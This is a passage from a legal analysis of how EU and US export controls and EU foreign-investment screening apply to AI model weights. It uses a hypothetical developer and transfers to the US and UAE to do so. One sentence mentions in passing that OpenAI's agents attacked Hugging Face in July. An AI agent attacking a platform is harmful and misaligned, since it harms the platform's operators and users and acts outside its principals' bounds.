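According to the unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the rule also made weights produced outside the United States subject to American law if they came from a facility equipped with certain advanced chips or computers that were themselves subject to it (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Fine-tuning or compressing the model did not remove it from the entry. If D's model had passed the threshold and the French cluster had used such chips, D would have needed an American licence to send the weights from France to its partner in the UAE, even if they had never been in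 the United States.

D could have used an exception to store the weights with companies from the United States and a group of close allies, but only in facilities that met strict security standards. The weights had to be on devices that held no other organisation's data, and the operator had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator had to limit access to a narrow interface, such as one for sending prompts and receiving answers. For one terabyte of weights, this restriction would apply to any connection that can send out about 63 kilobytes a second or more.

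AGORA also reproduces guidance for cloud companies that helped to train a model above the threshold for customers from most other countries. They were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. An authority that relies on developers to report themselves could use similar guidance, because a cloud company knows roughly how much computing power a customer has rented, even though it may not know what the customer's model can do.

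The virus model would fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations, as would many models trained on the outputs of a larger one. More efficient training methods could let developers build a model below the threshold that is as capable as one above it. The rule also did not cover publication, so a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company could have posted them online without a licence. Lawmakers could justify this as a way to protect open research, but not as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

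American companies never had to comply in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed entry 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights.

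The new American rule focuses on chips and remote access to them. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres in any country if they provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Exports of such chips to the UAE also need a licence, except to approved recipients. D's partner might therefore struggle to buy the hardware it needs to run the model. If the partner already has enough computing power, however, it would not face that obstacle, and the rule does not replace the licence that 4E091 would have required for the weights.

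SIPRI suggests that EU governments could add entries for particular sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition, which would be narrower than a compute threshold. The entries could include technical limits that make the related data and models easier to classify. Governments could also publish guidance on the two tests. The new entries would help the French laboratory more than D, whose model isn't designed for a particular use. To add D's weights to the list, the member states would have to agree on a property that general models share. Both the AI Act and the American rule have used training compute as that property.

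## Export controls on unlisted models and electronic transfers

D's general-purpose model is probably not on the EU list, so D can normally copy the weights abroad without permission. The Dual-Use Regulation can still require authorisation for an unlisted item if someone may use it for certain purposes, such as making biological weapons. These catch-all controls apply only to exports. D sends its weights out of France over a network, so the controls cover them only if an electronic transfer counts as an export.

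### Exports without a shipment

Under Article 2(2)(d) of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, or making it available in electronic form to people or companies outside that territory. The exporter is whoever decides to transmit it or make it available, so in D's case the exporter is D, not the company that hosts the French cluster.

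Germany's export control authority, BAFA, explains "making available" in *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)*, a guide that is not legally binding. Under the guide, an export occurs when a company deliberately gives someone outside the Union access to technology and can no longer control or prevent its use, even if nobody downloads it. BAFA's examples include a foreign group company with access to the firm's intranet and an employee who can open company files on a business trip. Access by an IT administrator abroad does not count if the company effectively prevents them from reading the technology.

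D might therefore be exporting its weights long before it copies the finished model to the United States. If engineers in California can open the files on the French cluster during training, D has arguably made them available in the United States. If the engineers can only start and stop the run, D is probably not exporting anything yet. French and Irish authorities need not follow BAFA, but they apply the same definition of export.

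Posting weights online for anyone to download also makes them available abroad. BAFA treats the first online publication of listed research results as an export, in line with the first Dutch judgment on the bird flu paper. If a website gives the files to anyone who registers, BAFA considers them public from then on. If the developer decides on each request individually, the files are not public, and each transfer of listed weights to an approved user abroad could need authorisation.

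### Access to weights and access to answers

A customer who uses a model through a website receives text but not the weights, so under the wording of Article 2(2)(d), D has not sent the customer the model. An authority could still argue that D has made a program available, and BAFA mentions software used online among the cloud services that can involve exports. But BAFA's test favours D, because D keeps the files, can limit what the customer does and can end the access at any time.

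A model's answers could also be exports. If D's model sent a user in Abu Dhabi detailed instructions for making a listed missile part, the text could be listed technology. D would argue that it never decided to transmit instructions it had not seen. The authority could reply that D decided to connect the model to foreign users. The regulation does not settle the point, but D would be in a weak position if it knew that the model gave such answers and left the model running.

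### Cloud storage and encryption

The European Union (2021, recital 11) suggests using general or global licences, or a common interpretation of the rules, to make it easier to send technology to the cloud. A general licence is open to every exporter that meets its conditions, while a global licence covers several exports by one company.

BDLI (2020), the German aerospace industry's trade association, asked that storing encrypted technology in a cloud should not count as an export until a third party gets access. BAFA takes the opposite view in its guide, saying that encrypting a file does not remove the need for authorisation, though it can help a company show that it has good internal controls. Storing technology on a server outside the Union can be an export, and so can giving someone outside the Union access to a server in Frankfurt.

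BDLI's proposal makes technical sense because encrypted weights are useless without the key, but BAFA's rule is easier to enforce because it is easier to find out where a file went than who has held the key. Germany also has general authorisation No 44 for certain exports by electronic means. France and Ireland have no comparable authorisation, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), which compiles the measures member states have notified under the regulation.

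### Weapons and embargoed countries

The catch-all controls apply only to dual-use items, which can include software and technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. If model weights count as software or technology, D's model easily qualifies, even if D did not design it for a weapon.

Article 4(1) covers unlisted items that are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them, to any destination outside the Union. It also covers items for a military end-use in a country under an EU, OSCE or UN arms embargo, and parts for military goods already exported illegally from the Union.

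What D has to do depends on what it knows.

| What the exporter knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| An authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for such a use | It needs authorisation |
| It is itself aware that the item is intended for such a use | It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation |
| It only has grounds for suspicion | It needs authorisation if its member state has adopted this stricter rule |

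Fifteen member states and parts of Belgium have adopted the stricter rule, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Ireland is one of them, but France and Germany are not.

Suppose the partner in the UAE asks D strange questions about growing a dangerous bacterium. If D's Irish subsidiary decides whether to send the weights, its suspicion is enough to require authorisation. If the American parent decides to send them from the French cluster, France is responsible, because the exporter has no establishment in the Union and the files are in France. Suspicion alone would then not require authorisation, but D would need it if a French official who knew of the questions informed D that the model might be intended for a weapon.

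The weapons control depends on how someone plans to use the model, not on what the model can do. D could send a partner a model that gives excellent advice on biological weapons, and Article 4 would not apply if nobody had any indication that the partner wanted that advice. This test makes sense for a pump or a valve, which has thousands of harmless buyers, but it is less convincing for a model that the partner can copy and pass on to people D has never heard of.

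The military control covers only three kinds of "military end-use": building the item into listed military goods; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods; and using unfinished products in an arms factory. The control would apply if D knew that its partner would pass the model to a company in Sudan, which is under an EU arms embargo, for use in a drone's targeting system. It probably would not apply if the Sudanese army wanted the model to plan fuel deliveries. An arms factory that used the model to design a rifle would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether software can be "analytical equipment".

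The UAE is not under an EU, OSCE or UN arms embargo, so this part of Article 4 does not stop D from supplying an unlisted model to the country's armed forces. SIPRI suggests extending military end-use controls to certain high-risk destinations and users, including cases where an AI model might contribute to serious human rights violations. That would close much of this gap if governments also widened the definition of military end-use.

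### Surveillance tools

Article 5 requires authorisation to export unlisted cyber-surveillance items if an authority has told the exporter that they may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The control does not require an arms embargo, so it could apply to a sale to the police in Abu Dhabi.

The item must be "specially designed" for covertly monitoring people by extracting, collecting or analysing data from information or telecommunication systems. D's general model does not meet this condition, even if the police could use it to sort through intercepted messages. A version that D had fine-tuned to pick out protesters from those messages would probably meet it. As with the list, D could avoid the control by sending the general model and leaving the fine-tuning to the customer.

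Under Article 5, an exporter must notify the authority if it is aware of such a use "according to its due diligence findings". This wording implies that companies check their customers, whereas Article 4 refers only to what the exporter is aware of. A company that deliberately asked no questions would therefore find it harder to claim ignorance under Article 5. Nine member states, including Ireland, and the Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium also require authorisation when the exporter has only grounds for suspicion.

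### Technical assistance

The partner may also need technical assistance, which includes training, advice and the passing on of skills, in person or by electronic means. BAFA treats sharing knowledge as an export if the knowledge is stored somewhere, and as technical assistance if it is in someone's head. An engineer from Dublin who flies to Abu Dhabi with fine-tuning software on her laptop is exporting the software, and she is providing technical assistance when she explains to the partner's staff how to prepare the training data.

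Article 8 of the regulation covers technical assistance with listed items if it is connected with one of the uses in Article 4(1). The rules for unlisted items depend on national law. Ireland requires an engineer to get authorisation if the authority has told her that the model may be intended for such a use, and to notify the authority if she suspects this herself. France has notified neither rule. The Netherlands prohibits technical assistance for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and for missiles that can deliver them, rather than requiring a licence for it.

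These rules are useful because someone can adapt a general model for a weapon after it has left the Union. They cover help with that work only if the helpers are in the Union or come from it, so D's Californian engineers could advise the partner from their own offices without coming under Article 8.

### National lists

Article 9 lets a member state prohibit exports of unlisted items, or require authorisation for them, to protect public security or human rights. Nineteen member states had notified such measures or powers by May 2026. None of the entries reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union mentions AI or model weights.

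The national export control that comes closest to covering an AI model is a Latvian entry for software developed for intelligence services and specially designed to covertly extract, destroy or change information on computers. A model that a company trained to hack for such a service might fit this entry. Germany and Spain list certain surveillance software, and Germany also lists quantum computers and equipment for making chips. French orders control exports of helicopters, tear gas, quantum computers and advanced electronics. The Swedish and Finnish lists are in national legislation, which an exporter has to check separately.

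Some export controls still depend on physical borders. Lithuania, for example, prohibits the export of a long list of goods, including computers, through its road crossings to countries outside the Union. This measure would prevent D from driving a server containing its weights from Vilnius to Minsk, but not from sending the same files over the internet.

Article 10 allows one member state to use another's national list. If the Netherlands listed the weights of certain models, the French authority could require authorisation for D's transfer without listing them itself. It would first have to tell D that the weights might be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

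Some EU countries can control exports of unlisted items under national law. The Irish minister can require authorisation for an unlisted item or prohibit its export by order. A French decree from 2010 allows the authorities to restrict such exports for reasons of public security. These are probably the strongest powers any EU country has over D's copy for the UAE, because they apply even without an embargo or a planned weapon. D could challenge such a decision if the government could not explain what danger the transfer posed.

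### D's copies in the United States and the UAE

| | Copy to D's offices in the United States | Copy to the partner in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Weights unlisted | No authorisation, unless a catch-all control or national measure applies | No authorisation, unless a catch-all control or national measure applies |
| Weights listed | D can normally use general authorisation EU001 | D needs an individual or global authorisation |

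If the weights are unlisted, the same rules apply to both countries, though the authorities would have more reason to worry about an independent company than about D's own offices. If an authority added D's weights to the list, the destination would matter much more.

General authorisation EU001, in Annex II to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), covers exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It applies to most listed items but excludes some of the most sensitive. D would have to notify the authority within 30 days after its first export, and could not use EU001 if it knew that the weights were intended for a weapon. Otherwise, it could send a new version to California every night without seeking approval.

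The UAE is not on that list. Another general authorisation, EU007, covers software and technology that a company in the Union sends to a wholly owned subsidiary, or to a sister company with the same parent, in certain other countries. These include India, Brazil and Singapore but not the UAE. D's partner is also an independent company, so EU007 would not cover transfers to it in any country.

D would therefore have to apply for an authorisation and normally provide a statement of how the partner will use the model. The authority could refuse, or allow the export on conditions, such as a ban on passing the weights to anyone else. This is the only point where any of the six laws would let an authority examine the transfer for security risks before it happened. The United States is the easier destination, as it is under the GDPR's transfer rules, but here the reason is foreign policy rather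 than data protection.

D could also send the weights to California under EU001 and from there to the UAE. If D planned this from the start, an authority could treat the UAE as the real destination. If D decided on the second transfer a year later, EU law probably wouldn't stop it, and the US export control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

### Activities and copies that the controls miss

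Export controls do not apply to training. A foreign company can rent the French cluster, train a listed model on it and delete the model without exporting anything, as long as nobody outside the Union has access to the weights. The regulation does not cover imports either, so D could bring a model from California to Dublin without authorisation.

Most transfers between member states also need no authorisation, except for a short list of particularly sensitive items in Annex IV. Some countries, including Ireland, can require authorisation if a listed item is only passing through another member state on its way out of the Union, but France has not adopted that rule. D could send listed weights from France to Germany without a French authorisation, but it would still need one to send them on to the UAE.

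The larger problem is that authorities seldom see electronic exports. SIPRI says enforcement has to rely on special methods, such as audits that use digital forensics to reconstruct what happened. Some companies and researchers may not know they are exporters. If D only gave its partner a password, an audit might find only a changed setting in an access log and no copied file.

Exporters must keep export records for at least five years, which helps an auditor who already suspects D. An authority might also hear of the transfer through foreign investment screening. The Irish unit that licenses exports also does this screening, so it could learn about D's partner if that company buys a stake in an Irish firm.

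The penalties for a proven violation are serious. The Official Journal of the European Union gives the Irish maximum as €10 million or three times the value of the goods or technology, and five years in prison. French customs law also allows fines of up to three times the value. A court might struggle to value a copy of a model that nobody sells. Training the model could cost hundreds of millions of euros, but D might have given the partner its copy for free.

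### Changing the list when governments disagree

Under Article 17, the Commission can amend Annex I by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in the regulation. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, which they can extend by another two. The Commission may add only controls that the member states have accepted as members of the international export control groups or under treaties.

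The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block a new entry. The Commission avoided this problem in the 2025 update by relying on certain controls that the member states had themselves accepted. An exporter could object that governments do not accept a commitment "as members" of a group if the group has not adopted it. That objection has some force, but the wording could also cover commitments that most members of a group have made without a formal decision.

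Controls can start on national lists and later move to the EU list. Several countries listed quantum computers and chip technology before the EU did, and Finland reports that the 2025 update replaced all but four entries on its national list. A control on model weights could follow the same route, starting in one country and spreading through Article 10 until every government accepted it. If even one member state refused, Parliament and the Council could add the control to the EU list only through ordinary legislation.

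The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it between September 2026 and September 2028. In January 2024, the Commission proposed bringing the evaluation forward to the first quarter of 2025. It is unclear how far it had progressed by December 2026.

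## Investment screening of AI developers

Export controls apply when a developer sends its weights abroad. A foreign investor can buy part of the developer and so gain influence over weights that never leave the Union. Investment screening lets a government examine such a purchase beforehand and attach conditions to it or block it.

From 17 January 2028, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require every member state to screen foreign investments in certain sensitive companies. The 2019 regulation it replaces set up a system for exchanging information but did not require member states to have a screening law. Until the new rules apply, investors need permission only where national law requires it.

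### From filing to decision

Suppose that in 2028 a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi wants to buy 20% of a developer in Lyon, which would give the fund a seat on the developer's board. The developer has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 4(9), the fund has to apply to the French authorities and wait for the result before completing the purchase.

If the fund files a complete application on 1 March, France has 45 calendar days, until 15 April, for an initial review. Because a foreign government controls the fund, France must also notify the European Commission and the other member states within 15 days. The other governments then have 20 days to comment and the Commission has 30 days to issue an opinion, or longer if they ask for more information. France normally has to wait for these deadlines to pass before it decides. If the initial review leaves doubts,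 France opens an in-depth investigation, for which the regulation sets no time limit.

If the investor were private, France would usually have to notify the other member states only if it opened an in-depth investigation and the developer either had a subsidiary in another member state or took part in an EU programme such as Horizon Europe.

The Commission can propose conditions, but France alone decides whether to approve the deal, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. France must give the Commission's opinion "due consideration" and explain any disagreement. It may prohibit the deal only if no milder measure would address the risk. If the fund had bought the shares without asking for approval, France would have at least two years afterwards to examine the purchase, and could penalise the fund and order it to undo the deal.

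To impose conditions or a ban, France has to conclude that the investment is likely to harm "security or public order". Article 19 lists what it should consider, including the protection of critical technology and intellectual property. It also has to look at the investor, for example whether the fund is likely to strengthen a foreign country's military or must share information with foreign intelligence services. These criteria suit frontier models fairly well. France could refuse the investment because the fund might give a foreign army a model that is good at hacking. Careless model testing by the Lyon developer would hardly justify a refusal, since that danger exists whoever owns the shares.

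### Which AI companies need a foreign investor to ask first

Article 4(15)(c) requires prior authorisation if the target company "conducts research in or develops" the AI technologies in Annex I. Point 3 of that annex covers technology and know-how used for general-purpose models with systemic risk (the AI Act's class for the most capable models) and for AI systems based on them. It also covers other general-purpose models suitable for developing space or defence applications.

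The wording for that last group is ambiguous, but the phrase "suitable for the development of space or defence application" probably limits both the general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. If it limited only the systems, the annex would cover every general-purpose model, and lawmakers would have had no reason to mention models with systemic risk separately.

The fund would need permission even if the Lyon developer had no customers and had never released a model.

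The fund should not be able to avoid screening merely because the developer's model is unreleased. Its lawyers could argue that such a model is not a general-purpose model, because Annex I borrows the definition in Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which excludes models still in development. But the screening regulation expressly covers companies that only conduct research. The annex also refers to technology "used for" general-purpose models, so the developer's know-how could count if similar models already on the market use it.

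The borrowed threshold causes a more serious timing problem. A young company often needs investment to pay for its first large training run, so it may not have trained any model above 10^25 operations when the investor buys its shares. An authority could argue that the company is already researching technology for such models, and a business plan that included one would help to prove it. If the company had no such plan yet, the deal might go through without a filing. A country whose own law covers such companies could still examine the deal on its own initiative. Its law must allow this for at least 15 months after completion, but no more than five years.

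In another respect, the AI entry is surprisingly wide. The annex includes AI systems "based on" models with systemic risk, and many European companies build products on models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Read literally, the entry would require a three-person start-up in Porto building a booking assistant on one of these models to get clearance before an American investor took a large stake. The technology has to be "specifically related" to such a system, but the start-up's technology plainly is. Governments have to publish guidance on the scope of their screening, and they would be wise to say whether they want to examine companies like this one.

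The entry does not cover a company that only runs other people's models. D's French host is probably such a company, but France could classify it as critical digital infrastructure, and a foreign investor would then need authorisation. Screening also covers companies that develop listed dual-use items, whatever the size of their models.

### Changing the AI entry

Under Article 27, the Commission can amend only Annexes II, III and IV of the regulation by delegated act. These list EU programmes, technologies that matter for the risk assessment, and critical medicines. Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law to change the AI entry in Annex I. The Commission's first evaluation is due by 17 January 2031, three years after the rules start to apply, and must consider whether Article 4(15) needs amending.

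The Commission can still change the scope of the AI entry indirectly. The entry refers to Article 51 of the AI Act, so it should follow any change to the threshold there, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission change that threshold by delegated act. Suppose the Commission raised it to 10^26 operations because models of 10^25 had become ordinary. A foreign investor could then invest without permission in a company whose best model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, unless the Commission had designated the model individually or another entry applied. The Commission's choice of which models are risky enough for the AI Act would therefore also affect which companies foreigners may invest in freely. Article 4(16) would still allow a member state to keep a wider rule in its own law.

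### Purchases that escape the regulation

The European Union defines a foreign investment as one that creates lasting and direct links between a foreign investor and a "Union target", a company established under the law of a member state. The investment must also let the investor participate effectively in the target's management or control. A foreign fund could not avoid the rules by buying a Union target through a subsidiary in Luxembourg.

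Effective participation doesn't require a majority. Recital 15 mentions voting rights, board seats, contracts and a supplier's leverage. A chipmaker with 5% of a developer might therefore have effective participation if the developer could not train its next model without that company's chips. This could matter for Nvidia, which said in August 2026 that it had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs that develop advanced models, according to Fortune (2026). An investor needs no authorisation under the regulation if it buys shares purely for the financial return and does not intend to influence the company.

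D's American parent trains its model in France but is not a Union target, because renting a cluster does not create a French company. If the Abu Dhabi fund bought 20% of D in California, only the Irish subsidiary could bring the deal under the regulation. It is uncertain whether a stake in the parent would create the "direct" links with the subsidiary that the definition requires. Even if it did, Ireland could attach conditions to the subsidiary's work but would have little power over weights held in California.

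Without buying shares, an investor could pay the Lyon developer for a copy of the weights and hire the researchers who trained them. Fortune describes a similar deal in the chip industry, Nvidia's roughly $20 billion licensing and talent deal for the assets of the start-up Groq. The regulation would probably not apply to such a deal in Lyon, because the buyer would have no say in running the developer.

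Most reorganisations within a corporate group are exempt too. D could move its Irish subsidiary from one American holding company to another without permission. If D put a company in the UAE above the subsidiary, the exemption would not apply, because that company might have to obey a law on sharing information with Emirati intelligence services. But D could send model weights to Abu Dhabi without reorganising, and investment screening would not cover the transfer because copying a file is not an investment.

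### France and Germany before 2028

Each country will still make its own screening decisions, and A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between countries to remain (*EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*). France and Germany already define the AI companies they want to protect quite differently.

Claire Cheremetinski, deputy director general of the French Treasury, explained France's investment screening system to a parliamentary inquiry in February 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 16* (2026), the system has covered research and development on critical technologies with possible defence uses, including AI, since 2019. She mentioned no computing threshold. The Treasury has 30 working days to decide whether a deal needs further review and up to 45 more days to conduct that review. Companies cannot withhold business secrets from the Treasury.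 An investor that breaches the Treasury's conditions risks a fine of up to 10% of turnover or twice the value of the investment.

The French system covers the purchase of control of a company and of all or part of a line of business, which might include a deal to license a model and hire its developers. Since 2020, investors from outside the EU have also needed permission to pass 25% of the voting rights in an unlisted company, or 10% in a listed one. The Abu Dhabi fund could therefore buy 20% of an unlisted developer without permission, unless its other rights gave it control.

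Germany's list, in section 55a of its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, describes AI by what people can do with it. Since 2021 it has included products that can optimise their own algorithms and that people could use to automate cyberattacks, imitate people for disinformation, or conduct surveillance suited to repression. A non-EU investor must notify the purchase of 20% or more of the voting rights in a company that develops such products. A strong coding agent could fit this description even if its developer trained it with far fewer than 10^25 operations. The developer might object that a model with fixed weights does not optimise its own algorithms.

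| | France | Germany | EU minimum from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers covered | Those researching AI with possible defence uses | Those whose AI someone could use for cyberattacks, disinformation or repressive surveillance | Those researching or developing technology for models with systemic risk, or for space and defence |
| Stake in an unlisted company that requires a filing | More than 25%, or control | 20% | Any stake that gives effective participation |
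| New laboratory | No filing | No filing | No filing required |

The main weakness of a computing threshold is that more efficient training can keep a frontier model below it. The German approach avoids this weakness, but the EU's threshold is easier to apply.

France may have to change its 25% voting-rights threshold. Recital 20 lets countries set such thresholds, but Article 4(15) requires authorisation for any investment that gives the investor effective participation in a covered company. A 20% stake with a board seat may well give an investor that participation. France could lower the threshold for these companies or add a test based on influence.

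### Conditions on access to weights

Article 20(4) contains a non-exhaustive list of conditions that a country may attach to a deal, including limits on access to sensitive technology, changes to voting rights, cybersecurity measures and a duty to store certain data in the Union. France could approve the fund's purchase on condition that the fund's board member never gets access to the weights and that the developer stores them only in the EU. It could also require the developer to ask the government before giving the fund a copy. Such conditions could apply even to weights that are not on the dual-use list, so the deal might let France control a transfer that export law does not restrict.

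Cheremetinski said France attaches conditions to its approval of about half of the deals that fall under its screening system, a higher share than its European partners do.

The recent sale of LMB Aerospace to the American group Loar shows how far they can go. LMB, a company with 70 employees in Corrèze, makes electric motors and fans for equipment such as the Rafale fighter and nuclear submarines. With the sale, the French state obtained a special preference share that lets it reject new shareholders and oppose any transfer of sensitive activities to a third party. A state representative can also veto decisions to stop, sell or relocate the company's military work.

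The terms of a similar share in the Lyon developer would have to mention copies and remote access expressly. Moving an LMB production line to America would remove the machines from Corrèze, but copying the developer's weights would leave the originals in Lyon and the researchers still working there, so a court might not see any transfer of an activity.

The regulation sets no duration for conditions. They must be sufficient to resolve the risk, but EU law also requires them to be proportionate, so France could probably keep them for as long as the fund has influence and the weights are sensitive. The weights may not stay sensitive for long, since a freely downloadable model may match the developer's best one a year or two later. It would make sense for France to review the conditions regularly and apply them to the developer's future models as well.

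Conditions are less useful against transfers that have nothing to do with the investor. The regulation defines conditions as a way to resolve a risk "arising from a foreign investment", so France would struggle to justify a ban on sending the weights to an unrelated partner in Canada. A preference share can reach further because it gives the state rights of its own in the company. But the EU's Court of Justice has struck down several such "golden shares" for restricting the free movement of capital, so France would have to show a serious security reason.

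The government also has to check that the company obeys the conditions. The French armaments directorate was monitoring 277 letters of conditions in early 2026, and its officials make almost 900 visits a year to defence companies. They can see whether a workshop is still running, but they would need access logs, and people who can interpret them, to find out whether an employee has copied a file. If they discovered a copy of the model's weights in Abu Dhabi, France could order the fund to sell its shares but could not be sure that the fund had deleted the weights.

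### Nvidia, Hugging Face and Silo AI

On 2 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Hugging Face has three French founders, but it moved its headquarters to the United States in 2017 and is not legally a French company, as Alliancy's *L’open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* points out. It does have a Paris subsidiary with share capital of €10,000, according to Souveraine Tech.

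Qiaeru's *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* (2026), a blog post, argues that France could at best examine this subsidiary, because a New York corporation owns the platform and its 3 million models. That is probably right. The subsidiary's low share capital would not matter, and Nvidia might have to file in France if the Paris staff do research on AI with defence uses. But even if France blocked Nvidia from acquiring the subsidiary, Nvidia would still own the platform.

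Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder and not to require the use of its own chips there. If Hugging Face were a French company, France could perhaps have made this promise a binding condition, since Article 20(4) of the regulation allows commitments to keep supplying particular customers. But the regulation will not apply to this deal if it closes in the first half of 2027, as Nvidia expects, because Article 30 exempts investments completed by 17 January 2028.

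It is unclear whether any European country has screened Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face on security grounds. The deal still needs regulatory approvals, according to *Nvidia officially buys key AI platform, deal to close in 2027*, but the known enquiries concern competition. Cherney, Dastin and Godoy, in *Le ministère américain de la Justice enquête sur le rachat*, report that the US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would gain control of an essential distribution point for AI. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* also discusses antitrust reviews. No French screening decision appears to be public, but governments usually keep these procedures confidential, so one could exist.

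AMD's purchase of Silo AI is closer to the kind of deal the new regulation is meant to cover, because Silo AI was a Finnish company. AMD, an American chipmaker, agreed in July 2024 to buy it for about $665 million and completed the deal in August. Finland already had a screening law, but it focused on defence, security and services vital to society and did not list AI separately. No Finnish decision on the deal seems to be public either.

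The same purchase might not need authorisation even in 2028. Silo AI, one of Europe's better-known AI developers, had helped to train Poro, an open model with 34 billion weights, on about a trillion tokens of text. Training usually takes about six operations for each weight and token, so Poro would have taken roughly 2 × 10^23, a fiftieth of the AI Act's threshold. To require authorisation, Finland would have to show that Silo AI also worked on technology for larger models, built systems on someone else's larger models, or had a model suitable for defence.

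ASML's investment in the French developer Mistral AI would also be outside the regulation, because ASML is an EU company without a controlling foreign owner and so is not a foreign investor. The Dutch maker of chip equipment became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, with about 11%, as Qiaeru notes.

### Investments that leave the Union

The regulation covers only investments into the EU. If D's Irish subsidiary set up a joint venture in Abu Dhabi and contributed ten engineers and a copy of the weights, the regulation would not apply, and export controls would be the main obstacle.

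In January 2025, the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad since 2021 in AI, semiconductors and quantum technologies, to see whether sensitive knowledge was leaking. The recommendation is not binding, and as of December 2026 the EU does not appear to have followed it with a law that would let governments block such investments.

The United States has gone further than the EU, and since January 2025 has prohibited American investors from financing certain Chinese AI developers, including those that train systems with more than 10^25 operations. Those rules are about China, so they would not stop D's joint venture in the UAE.

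### A Paris laboratory and a 20% stake

Suppose that D, a foreign investor, opens a laboratory in Paris in 2028, hires 200 researchers and trains its next model there with more than 10^25 operations. The laboratory is a "greenfield" investment, meaning one that creates a new facility or company. Article 4(17) exempts greenfield investments from compulsory authorisation. A country may still choose to screen them, but the French system, as Cheremetinski described it, covers purchases of, and stakes in, existing businesses.

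This exemption makes economic sense because a new laboratory brings jobs and research to France and takes no existing company out of French ownership. The security case for it is weaker, because D could recruit half of the Lyon developer's staff, learn much of what they know, and send the finished weights to California. The Abu Dhabi fund, meanwhile, would have to wait for permission to buy its 20%, even if it left the developer's researchers and plans unchanged.

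Once the fund had its approval, the Lyon developer could train a much more capable model without going back to the authorities, unless a condition of the approval required it to. D's laboratory would come under the same rules only when another foreign investor wanted to buy into it. If D offered the fund 20% of its French company in 2029, the fund would have to file for approval, and France could set conditions on weights that D had been copying to California for a year.
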